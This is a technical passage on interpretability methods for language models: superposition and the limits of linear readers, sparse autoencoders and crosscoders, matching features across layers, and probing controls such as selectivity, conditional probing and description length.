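Overlap alone doesn't prevent exact reading. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with two overlapping features, "cat" and "happy". If "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), reading along (1, 0) also picks up 60% of the strength of "happy". Reading along (1, −0.75) instead gives exactly 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". If there are no more features than dimensions and no direction is a linear combination of the others, one matrix recovers all the features from every state, just as one matrix undoes a rotation.

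The example also shows that the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction in which the model writes it. Garg and colleagues construct cases where the two directions are nearly perpendicular for every feature, yet each reading is accurate.

No matrix can read all m features exactly from a state with d dimensions when m is greater than d and the features vary independently. A linear reader multiplies the state, W f, by a matrix V^T, so its readings are V^T W f. Because the state has only d entries, V^T W has rank at most d. The m readings can therefore vary in at most d independent ways, but exact readings would have to vary in m.

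Shi and colleagues give a bound on how much a linear reader can recover. If m features in d dimensions are independent and have equal variance, the reader explains on average at most d/m of that variance. For 50,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 8%.

A linear reader can explain only 8% of a feature's variance and still detect the feature reliably, as in the example where a test for "Paris" usually worked. The explained variance is low because the feature is rare. If 100 of 50,000 features are active on average, each one is active in 0.2% of states. In the other 99.8%, the right value is zero, so any noise in the reading counts as error. If the directions are spread evenly, the linear reader with the smallest squared error reduces this error by shrinking each reading by a factor of about 12. This changes neither the ranking of the readings nor how well a threshold separates present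 from absent.

A linear map can also reduce interference without removing it. Suppose 90% of the variance of the interference lies in a tenth of the dimensions. A map that discards those dimensions also discards about a tenth of the "Paris" signal, so the average reading for "Paris" falls from 0.50 to 0.45. But the noise falls from 0.156 to 0.049, and "Paris" now ranks first. In this way, a tuned lens could find a token that the logit lens misses, even if no direction had turned between the layers.

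### How many dimensions does each kind of reader need?

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, classify features by the kind of reader that can recover them. For a chosen tolerance ε, a feature is linearly recoverable if a linear reader, with a constant term if needed, can explain at least 1 − ε of its variance. It is non-linearly recoverable if only a non-linear reader can.

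In the example of two features in one dimension, the ReLU reader explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 99% at p = 0.01. The best linear reader explains 50%, however small p is. By this definition, the features are only non-linearly recoverable for tolerances between 1% and 50%. But a linear classifier that reports f_1 whenever h is above 1/2 is wrong only if both features are active, which happens once in 10,000 inputs at p = 0.01. A linear probe can therefore detect a feature's presence even when linear predictions of its strength score poorly.

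The number of dimensions a reader needs depends on the number of features, m, and on how many of them are active at once, k. It also depends on whether the reader has to work for every possible combination of active features or only for typical ones:

| Reader | What it achieves | Dimensions, up to constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Reads every combination to within a fixed error | k² log m are enough; at least (k² / log k) log(m/k) are necessary |
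| Linear, with random directions | Reads a typical combination to within a fixed error, with high probability | k log m are enough |
| Sparse optimisation | Reads every combination exactly | k log(m/k) are enough |

In all three cases, m can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions if k stays fixed. The difficulty for a linear reader comes from the number of features active at the same time.

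The k² comes from the worst case, in which all k overlaps have the same sign and add up. To keep the total error below ε, each overlap must be below about ε/k. The largest overlap among m random directions is roughly √(log m / d), so d must grow with k² log m. Garg and colleagues prove that no other choice of directions does much better, even if the reading directions differ from the writing directions. For a typical combination, the overlaps have mixed signs and largely cancel, so the interference grows only with √k.

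In the example with 4,096 dimensions, 100 active features chosen at random give an absent "Paris" a reading of around 0.16, positive or negative. If the active features were instead the 100 that overlap most positively with "Paris", the still absent feature would have a reading of about 5.

Vompa's bound guarantees that, with 50,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, every reading is within 0.5 of the true value with at least 99% probability if no more than 31 features of strength 1 are active. A threshold of 0.5 would then correctly identify all the active features. For 100 active features, the same guarantee needs about 12,900 dimensions. The bound is somewhat cautious, so fewer dimensions may be enough in practice.

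Sparse optimisation finds the combination of features with the smallest total strength that exactly reproduces the state. If "Paris" has a high dot product with the state only because it overlaps with features already in the combination, adding it would not help reproduce the state, so it gets a strength of zero. But this method requires the directions of all the features, which researchers first have to estimate for a language model.

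A model can therefore store features linearly, as a sum of directions, even if no linear reader recovers them well. For this reason, Garg and colleagues treat linear storage and linear reading as separate claims. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) states the linear representation hypothesis without requiring linear reading. It requires only that few features are active at once and that the matrix of their directions has properties that make sparse recovery possible.

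### Features that occur together

The estimates so far treat features as independent, but many features of text occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained networks like the toy model on text from Wikipedia. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. When the network had few dimensions, or when training included weight decay, words with related meanings had similar directions. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" on the same side as "December".

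Interference can improve a reading in this arrangement. A passage that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas, so when "December" raises the reading of "Christmas", the reading is often more accurate. If the passage lists all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" cancel out.

Correlated features can also be an exception to the rank argument. If m features together vary in only d independent ways, a linear reader can recover all of them exactly from d dimensions. For example, two dimensions are enough for three features if the third is always the average of the other two. Word combinations in real text come close to such a pattern but don't fit it exactly, so some harmful interference remains. The ReLU can filter out part of it.

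Weight decay favours this solution because it needs smaller weights. To store m features separately and filter the interference, the network needs directions of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to about m. If the features share d directions that capture most of their variation, the sum is only d. The solution also depends on the number of available dimensions. Prieto and colleagues also used 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a ring. With fewer than six dimensions, the network reproduced the ring. With six to ten, it arranged the features in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension.

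In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, features that always occurred together got perpendicular directions if there was room and neighbouring directions otherwise. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, where the ReLU removes the interference between them.

The same overlaps mislead a reader when an unusual combination occurs, as in Vompa's example of "Christmas in July". Suppose "Christmas" has a dot product of 0.5 with "December" and −0.5 with "July". A passage about December that has nothing to do with Christmas gives "Christmas" a reading of 0.5. A passage about Christmas in July gives 1 − 0.5, which is also 0.5, so the reading of "Christmas" alone can't distinguish the two passages. A researcher who sees "Christmas" in a lens therefore needs to know what the lens shows for comparable texts about December that don't involve Christmas.

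Correlation can also make the interference much larger than √(k/d). If 100 active features each have a dot product of 0.01 with "Paris", they raise its reading by 1, twice the strength of "Paris" in the example. Subtracting a constant can't remove this shift if it depends on the topic.

### Can the model use what a linear reader misses?

Superposition arguably should not hide much from linear readers. A model can only use a feature if some component reads it, and transformer components start by reading the state linearly. MLP neurons and the unembedding take dot products with the normalised state, and attention heads multiply it by matrices. Elhage and colleagues point out that a neuron can select a linearly stored feature in a single step, which would make linear storage useful to the model.

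Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, state the argument as a theorem. If a component reads a feature along a fixed vector, the part of the state perpendicular to that vector doesn't affect the reading. The relevant information must therefore lie along that vector's direction in every text. As evidence, they compared the states for words such as "France" with those for indirect descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Across four sets of categories in Llama 3 8B, the word's state was more similar to the states for descriptions of the same category than to those for other categories in 86 to 98% of attention heads.

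The theorem applies only to features that a linear map can recover, so it doesn't prove that every feature a model uses can be recovered this way. Saurez and colleagues provide a counterexample themselves. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide whole numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear output step with an MLP. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same states reached about 20%. That is far better than guessing, which would be right about 1% of the time, but the probe missed most of what the MLP could use. In some training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in those runs too.

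Ordinary transformers have a linear output step, but their MLPs apply a non-linear function after the first dot product, which can filter out interference in that dot product. In the earlier example of 50,000 features, with 100 active on average and each with a strength of 1, the best linear reader explains about 8% of a feature's variance. A neuron can instead subtract 0.5 from the dot product, apply a ReLU and double the result. Its output explains about 90% of the variance, because it is zero in nearly every state where the feature is absent. A model can therefore use readings that would be far too noisy for a ranked token list.

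A single neuron can't detect a feature that no linear probe can detect. A ReLU never reverses the order of two dot products, so if the neuron's output separates states with the feature from states without it, a threshold on the dot product does too. Garg and colleagues found that, for the same reason, adding a constant to each dot product and applying a ReLU does not significantly lower the number of dimensions needed in the worst case.

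Several neurons or layers can do more together than one can alone. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out a form of sparse optimisation in steps, by estimating the active features, comparing the estimate with the state and correcting the errors. If language models do this, their later layers could recover features that no linear reader can recover from the same earlier state. Vompa stresses that the connection between these results and real language models is still speculative.

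## Can overlapping features be separated before they are read?

One way to avoid interference is to work out which features a state contains before measuring any of them. Sparse optimisation does this by searching a list of directions, called a dictionary, for the combination that reproduces the state with the smallest total strength. The result is called a sparse decomposition.

### Three directions in a plane

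Suppose a residual stream with two dimensions represents three features. "The text is about travel" has the direction (1, 0), "the text is about France" has (0.6, 0.8), and "Paris comes next" has (0, 1). Feature strengths are never negative.

| Active features | State | Dot products with travel, France, Paris | Sum with the smallest total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| France 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2, 2, 1.6 | France 2 |
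| Paris 1.6 | (0, 1.6) | 0, 1.28, 1.6 | Paris 1.6 |
| Travel 1, Paris 1 | (1, 1) | 1, 1.4, 1 | France 1.25, travel 0.25 |

The dot product for "Paris" is 1.6 in the first two states, although only the second contains that feature, so no threshold on the dot product can separate them. Decomposition can separate them because each state lies exactly along one dictionary direction. "Travel" and "Paris" together would also rebuild the first state, but with a total strength of 2.8 instead of 2.

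Both methods fail on the third state. "France" has the highest dot product although it is absent, and the decomposition includes it too, because the coefficients 1.25 and 0.25 have a smaller sum than the true coefficients, 1 and 1. In a plane, decomposition is reliable only when one feature is active at a time, but in a stream with thousands of dimensions it can be reliable with many more.

### Learning the dictionary

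Nobody knows a language model's feature directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that estimates them from a large collection of states, without labels. In its basic form, it computes

z = ReLU(U h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

The first line is the encoder. For each entry of z, called a latent, it takes one dot product with the state h, adds a constant and applies the ReLU. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the state by adding up the columns of D, each multiplied by its latent, and a constant vector c. The columns have length 1 and form the dictionary. Training minimises

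loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ (z_1 + z_2 + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises total strength and pushes most latents to zero, but it also makes the others too small. If one feature of strength f is active, the loss is (f − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = f − λ/2. Later designs avoid this. TopK keeps the k largest latents, with no penalty on size, and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU leaves a latent unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

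The encoder does not search for the sparsest sum, so it can fail to separate overlapping features, as the example shows. A "Paris" latent can take its dot product with (−4/3, 1), which gives 1.6 for the second state and 0 for the first. No vector does the same for "France", because its direction lies between the other two and any dot product that grows with "France" also grows with "travel" or "Paris". TopK with k = 1 handles both states correctly by keeping only the largest of the three original dot products. Shi and colleagues recount an argument for simple encoders: a model's own layers also apply a simple function to dot products, so they may be unable to use a feature that only a longer search could find. The argument's proponents did not test it.

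Sparsity can also merge features that a reader would want to keep apart. The word "snake" has the features "this is the word snake" and "begins with s". If these have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 each, two latents add 2 to the sparsity penalty, while a single latent along the diagonal adds 1.41. Training may therefore build "begins with s" into the "snake" latent and leave the general "begins with s" latent at zero on that word. Researchers call this absorption, and it makes a latent at zero weak evidence that the state lacks the feature. In Gemma-2-2B, according to Shi and colleagues, a design with nested dictionaries reduced a measure of first-letter absorption from 0.49 to 0.05.

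### Linking a latent to the output

Multiplying a latent's direction by W_U gives only its direct effect on the logits. To include its effect through later layers, researchers subtract the latent's contribution, z_i times its column of D, from the state and run the rest of the model. The change in the output is the latent's effect on that text. Researchers can also measure how much the subtraction changes latents in a later layer.

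Such tests matter because the reconstruction loss favors high-variance directions, whether or not they affect the output. Shi and colleagues describe a case from 2024 in which an ordinary SAE assigned 593 latents to a cluster around one high-variance direction. At positions after the first token, replacing the component along that direction with values from other texts barely changed the model's output. A second SAE, trained to preserve both later states and the model's output distribution, used two latents for the same cluster.

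### Do latents read better than probes?

Before SAEs became common, researchers looked for features in single neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which Shi and colleagues summarise, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues used probes restricted to a few neurons to test for more than a hundred properties in the Pythia models. They found neurons in the middle layers that detected French text or program code. Removing one French neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. In early layers, single neurons responded to both a compound word and unrelated word sequences, but the sum of three neurons separated one such compound almost perfectly from other combinations. Superposition would be expected to produce this pattern, although the study did not try to show that the models had more features than neurons.

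SAE latents should have an advantage over neurons, since training chooses their directions to separate features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes on these latents outperform ordinary probes. The researchers used 113 two-class datasets, on topics from grammar to whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They encoded each text's last-token state at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B with an existing SAE, then kept the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the classes. They compared a logistic regression on these latents with five methods applied directly to the state, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

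One study tested whether having an SAE probe helps researchers by selecting the method with the best validation score, with and without the SAE probe among the candidates, and comparing the two choices on new data. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe was selected on 14 datasets, but including it slightly lowered the average score. Including it did not help when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes had no advantage when some labels were randomly wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed systematically from the training texts.

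For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French. The latent was not active on the French phrase.

Earlier, Bricken and colleagues (2024) found that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes on one dataset when they used each latent's highest value across all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled latents this way, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of 60 datasets. That fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also used all tokens, through learned attention weights.

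These results are not evidence against superposition. A probe trained on labels can learn a direction that avoids much of the interference, so it may not need a dictionary. A single SAE latent, like a single neuron, can rank texts better than a linear probe mainly by using a better direction, and the SAE would have to learn that direction from unlabelled states. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even the model's true features might give only a mild advantage in these tests.

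One latent did have an advantage on a grammar dataset. About 25% of the dataset's labels were wrong, according to a majority vote of three language models. Measured against the corrected labels, a probe trained on the original labels and a single latent for ungrammatical text were about equally accurate overall, but the latent was clearly more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. The labelling errors were probably systematic. A probe can learn to reproduce such errors, while a single latent leaves little room for fitting them.

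### What the reconstruction leaves out

Information that no latent represents remains in the reconstruction error, h − ĥ. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) measured the size of this error and its effect on predictions. They allowed 32 active latents per state and replaced states with their reconstructions while the model ran.

| Model | Variance left unexplained | Increase in loss |
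|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 9.5% | 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.0% | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 0.35 |

If the loss is in nats, as is usual, an increase of 0.40 means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by a third. For Gemma, it fell by more than three quarters. The Llama reconstruction left out more variance than the Gemma one but raised the loss much less, so unexplained variance is a poor guide to how much predictive information is missing. Each of these SAEs also had to reconstruct activations from every layer of its model, although Lawson and colleagues report comparable results for SAEs trained on single layers.

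### Matching features between layers

Drift can make a dictionary mislabel a state that it reconstructs well. In the example, "France" and "Paris" are 37 degrees apart. If the next layer turned every direction clockwise by that angle, a state with only "Paris" active would point in the old "France" direction. The old dictionary would reconstruct it perfectly but label it "France". Oskin measured an average turn of 29 degrees per layer in small models, so a 37-degree turn is not extreme.

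Researchers therefore usually train a separate SAE for each layer and match the latents afterwards. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) pairs each latent with the latent in another layer's SAE whose direction has the highest cosine similarity. This method needs no text, but it can miss a feature whose direction changes between layers. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared when latents were active, which does not depend on their directions.

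In GPT-2 small, Balcells and colleagues followed a feature for panic through the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 from each layer to the next. But at a correlation threshold of 0.95, more than half of all features had no counterpart in the neighbouring layer, and in later layers the share rose to 80%. Some features seemed to merge. When a feature for Estonia was active, a feature for the Baltic region and one for Estonian names were almost always active one layer earlier.

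A feature could also seem to disappear because the next layer's SAE failed to learn it. Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing features in that SAE's reconstruction error and found no sign of them. But they searched along each feature's old direction, so they could have missed a feature that had changed direction and that the SAE had not learned.

One experiment suggests that similar directions are a poor guide to which features affect each other. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-160M's states before and after one layer, and on what the MLP in that layer added. They looked for triples in which a feature of the earlier state and a feature of the MLP's output together predicted one in the later state. To test a triple, they removed the MLP feature's contribution and measured the change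 in the later feature. The change was at least two standard deviations in 38,125 triples. In 88.0% of these, neither the earlier state's feature nor the MLP's had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the later feature. In Gemma-3-4B, where they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples, the share was 53.6%.

These percentages do not show how many features changed direction, because the later feature may be a new one. The threshold is also lenient for rare features. A latent that is 1 on 0.2% of tokens and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of about 0.045, so a change of 0.09 counts as strong. Droste and colleagues also measured the effect with no model layer between the removed contribution and the measured state, so the result depends on the later feature's encoder. The encoder's vector can differ from the feature's dictionary direction, as it does for the "Paris" latent, whose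 encoder vector is (−4/3, 1).

Other work finds more continuity between layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced connected features in an image model. The next-layer feature with the most similar direction was always in the traced set and had the strongest connection at all but three pairs of layers. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) examined a feature in layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B. It found similar features in the adjacent layers and estimated that the feature's pattern forms and works mainly in layers 26 to 29.

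### One dictionary for all layers

Training one dictionary on every layer removes the need to match latents across layers. Lawson and colleagues treated each layer's state as a separate training example for a single SAE. Because the residual stream carries vectors forward, they expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on. Over many texts, latents were active at several layers, but on any one token a latent was usually active at only one layer.

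They measured this with the variance of the layer number. Suppose a latent is active only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 9 on the rest. Its variance is 9 over all tokens and 0 for any single token. In the real models, a latent's variance for a single token was only about 1 to 10% of its variance over all tokens.

Drift could produce this result. Each latent in this SAE has one fixed direction, so a feature that changes direction across layers has to be represented by different latents, and the same latent can represent different features at different layers. Short-lived features could also explain the result. Lawson and colleagues tried to reduce drift by applying tuned lens maps before the encoder. On single tokens, latents were then active at somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern remained. The tuned lens corrects drift only partially, because its training aligns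 information that matters for the output and puts little pressure on it to align anything else.

A crosscoder lets a feature have a different direction at each layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained one on all layers of an 18-layer model:

z = ReLU(U_1 h_1 + … + U_18 h_18 + b)

ĥ_l = D_l z + c_l

Each latent has one strength per token position and a separate column in each layer's matrix D_l. The column's length shows how strongly the feature appears at layer l, and its direction is the feature's direction in that layer's activation space. The sparsity penalty multiplies the latent's strength by the sum of these lengths across layers.

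Most features were strongest at one layer and tapered off before and after it, often gradually, and many remained substantial across most of the network. Their directions were much more stable than expected by chance but still drifted considerably, even at layers where the feature remained strong. Some barely changed direction while they were active, and others changed rapidly throughout the model. When Lindsey and colleagues compared states before an MLP with the MLP's output, features present in both had only weakly similar directions on average. The researchers suggest that MLPs pass on many features with the same content but in a different direction. The results are preliminary, and the analysis across layers covers only one model.

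A crosscoder can also make a feature seem to arise earlier than it does. Its encoder combines all layers, so a latent can take its value from layer 15 and still have a decoder direction at layer 5, if something in the earlier state tends to accompany the feature. A latent for "Paris comes next" could then have a decoder direction at a layer that represents only "the text is about France". Lindsey and colleagues also trained a version in which each latent reads from one layer and reconstructs only that layer and later ones. This prevents a latent from using information from later layers, but the version needed a dictionary three to four times as large to perform as well as the full crosscoder.

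### Does the dictionary describe the model?

An SAE returns latents for any collection of vectors, whether or not a model built them from sparse features. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which SAEs whose directions were close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests, so high scores on those tests are little evidence that the learned directions belong to the model. Barez and colleagues list duplicate features and features that change with the random seed among the known problems with SAEs.

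An SAE represents features as straight directions, which may be wrong for some features. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle within a two-dimensional subspace, and changing a state within that subspace changes their answers to questions about days. An SAE needs several latents to cover such a circle, and these can look like several features. Shi and colleagues point out that the circle could also result from several correlated one-dimensional features, so the example doesn't settle whether the model itself uses one circular feature or several straight ones.

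Saurez and colleagues reply that the model reads its states linearly, which requires straight directions. They also report that SAEs trained without class labels learned features aligned with the states for class names such as "France". This is evidence that some latents match directions in the model that researchers can find in another way, but it is weak evidence about the many latents with no obvious name to compare them with.

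A dictionary can be used to read information from a state even if its features are ones the model doesn't use. An ordinary SAE computes its latents from that state alone, so if a latent predicts a property of new texts better than a suitable baseline, the state contains information about that property.

Claims about what the model uses need a stronger comparison, which is available for one task in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Earlier work had identified the properties the model uses for this task, so Makelov and colleagues could build a reference dictionary from the average state for each value of each property. According to Shi and colleagues, SAEs trained on this task came close to the reference when the researchers preserved, removed or edited the relevant features. SAEs trained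 on general text did worse on every test, but they also received less tuning.

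## When is information absent rather than hidden?

In one sense, a model's own prediction is never missing from a layer, because the remaining layers compute it from that layer's activations. This is true even when the logit lens, a tuned lens and a sparse autoencoder all fail to find "Paris" in a middle layer and the model seems not to have computed it yet.

A transformer's weights stay fixed during inference, so running the remaining layers on the layer-l states at position t and all earlier positions gives the model's exact output distribution at t. If information is measured as Shannon did, by how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, then every layer contains all the information about the model's prediction, and so do the embeddings.

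The argument applies to the layer as a whole, but a single position can lack the information. Before the first attention step, the state at the second "plasma" contains only that token and its position, so no reader could tell from it that a phrase is repeating. After attention mixes in earlier tokens, information is rarely absent in this strict sense. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different texts lead to different states, even when only a single state is read. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which uses the last-layer states at all positions, cites a proof that in GPT-2 only one text fits any such set of states, but finding that text efficiently is difficult.

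Computers round their numbers, which somewhat weakens the guarantee that different texts produce different states. A state with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, and a token from GPT-2's vocabulary carries at most 15.6 bits. Different texts therefore have to share states only beyond about 4,200 tokens, although rounding could merge some shorter ones. A state that identifies the text also determines the model's prediction, so a claim that information is absent has to specify which methods can't recover it from the state.

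### Information that a reader can use

Xu and colleagues supply a measure that depends on the reader. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), one first chooses a class V of readers, such as all linear ones. Each reader f turns a state x into a probability distribution over labels y, and its loss is the average of −log2 f[x](y), the number of bits by which the true label surprises it. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest loss that any reader in V can reach with the state, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest loss without it. The usable information is the difference:

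I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

The class V has to include readers that ignore the state, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions, with a suitable loss, it gives the variance they explain. The claim that features in superposition can be recovered linearly is therefore about the information usable by one class of readers, the linear ones.

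Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. An intercepted message contains as much Shannon information about the sender's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation could break the code. For a reader who can't break it, the usable information is close to zero. Decryption raises the usable information, but no processing of a message can increase the Shannon information it contains about anything else.

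The layers of a transformer can create usable information in the same way. For the model told either to answer honestly or to lie, let a be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let b be 1 for "be honest" and −1 for "lie". The answer is given by the product a × b, but not by any weighted sum of a and b. If all four combinations are equally common, a middle layer that represents a and b separately has 1 bit of Shannon information about the answer, but linear readers can use none of it. If a later layer computes a × b and writes it along a separate direction, the information usable by linear readers rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the Shannon information stays at 1 bit.

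### Readers that do the model's work

A small neural network could get the answer from the middle layer in this example by doing the multiplication itself. A wide enough class of readers even includes the rest of the model, which can compute the answer from the embeddings alone. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from states that preserve the input.

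"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. The probe labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using representations from ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag.

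| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with far fewer hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The large network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, yet it could memorise far more. It also more often mislabelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", perhaps because it combined the final "s" with evidence that the word was part of a name.

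*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task because its random tags make a word like "love" either always a noun or always a verb, so the task rewards pure memorisation and hardly resembles language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the states came from a model with random weights. Selectivity therefore depends on how easily a probe can identify the word from the state, as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. This affects comparisons between layers. The linear probe scored slightly lower on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to identify from the second layer and that the probe relies less on word identity there.

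Researchers can also design a control to test for a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes had to separate states that led to success on a task from states that didn't. Success was more common at some positions than at others, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, with an average AUC difference of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

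Another control applies the same reader to an untrained network. Random weights preserve much of the input but contain nothing learned from text, so a reader that succeeds on them must be computing the answer itself. However, a reader can score about the same on trained and untrained networks for different reasons. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.3% on an untrained network that used ELMo's word embeddings, almost as high as on ELMo's second layer. But its selectivity was only 20.6 on the untrained network, so it probably relied more on the identity of the word there. The similar scores therefore don't show that the second layer contributes nothing.

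### Information beyond the input

A more direct comparison trains one reader on the state and another on the input alone, then subtracts the scores. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, describe a case in which this goes wrong. Suppose a state represents the part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love". Most words aren't ambiguous, so a reader of the word's embedding scores higher, and the subtraction suggests that the state has nothing to offer. Yet the state contains exactly what the embedding lacks. Conditional probing therefore gives one reader both the baseline B and the state, and compares it with a reader of the baseline alone:

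I_V(state → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, state)

In RoBERTa, a transformer related to BERT, simple subtraction showed information about parts of speech fading in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information missing from the embedding stayed usable much deeper into the network, so the layers had mainly lost what the embedding already contained. In ELMo, conditional probing reduced the first layer's advantage over the second from 0.04 to 0.02 bits per word. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the embedding did not change the trends.

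Conditional probing can also find information that neither source provides alone. Suppose one entry of the state is the answer plus an offset that depends on the current token. A linear reader can't separate the two from the state alone, but it can subtract the offset if it is also given the token. The state then contributes information about the answer, although a later layer could use it only if it also had access to the token.

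The controls described so far compare final scores, which don't measure how much a probe had to learn to reach them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this effort in bits. In its setup, a sender has the states and their labels, and a receiver has only the states. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. With 45 equally likely tags, each label in the first block takes about 5.5 bits. If the labels have a simple relation to the states, the probe finds it early and the remaining labels take few bits. A probe that has to memorise the labels word by word needs more blocks before the number of bits per label falls.

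Accuracy was misleading on ELMo's word embeddings, where a probe with two hidden layers scored higher on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the random tags took 302,000 bits to transmit and the real ones 173,000. On the first layer after the embeddings, the random tags took 515,000 bits (0.54 per word) and the real ones 96,000 (0.10 per word). Description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, also separated ELMo from a version with random weights above the embeddings. On a larger set of part-of-speech labels, accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo and 95.7% for the random version, while the codes took 192,000 and 294,000 bits. A short code shows that the relation between state and label is simple, but the input may already have the same relation to the label, so researchers still need to compare the result with the one for the embeddings.

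### A worked comparison

The losses in this example are invented. A model reads an instruction to be honest or to lie, then a statement such as "Seven is odd" about a number from 1 to 100. Researchers want to know whether, at layers 5 and 15, the last position already contains the answer the model will give, "True" or "False". The two answers are equally common, so always giving each a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit. The input is the embedding of the number plus the embedding of the instruction. To make the random labels, the researchers call each number odd or even at random and change the answers to match.

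| Reader | What it reads | Loss at layer 5 | Loss at layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, "True" against "False" | State | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| Linear | Input only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear | Untrained model's state | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear | Input and state | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Linear, random labels | Input and state | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Neural network | Input only | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Neural network | Untrained model's state | 0.26 | 0.28 |
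| Neural network | Input and state | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Neural network, random labels | Input and state | 0.24 | 0.24 |

At layer 15, adding the state lowers the linear reader's loss from 1.00 to 0.22 bits, so the state gives linear readers 0.78 bits that they can't get from the input. The reader learns almost nothing from random labels or an untrained model, so memorisation doesn't explain its success. The logit lens does no better than a constant guess, so the answer is hidden at this layer.

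At layer 5, the state lowers the linear reader's loss by only 0.01 bits, so the answer is absent there for linear readers of this position. The neural network reader has a loss of 0.19, which is 0.81 bits better than guessing, but this improvement reflects the reader's own computation. It reaches 0.20 from the input alone and 0.26 from an untrained model. It has evidently memorised which numbers are odd and combined this with the instruction. Its success on random labels confirms that it can memorise a list of 100 numbers.

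Description length would also show this. For 2,000 prompts, it might be 600 bits for the linear reader at layer 15 and 1,100 bits for the network at layer 5, although their final losses are almost the same.

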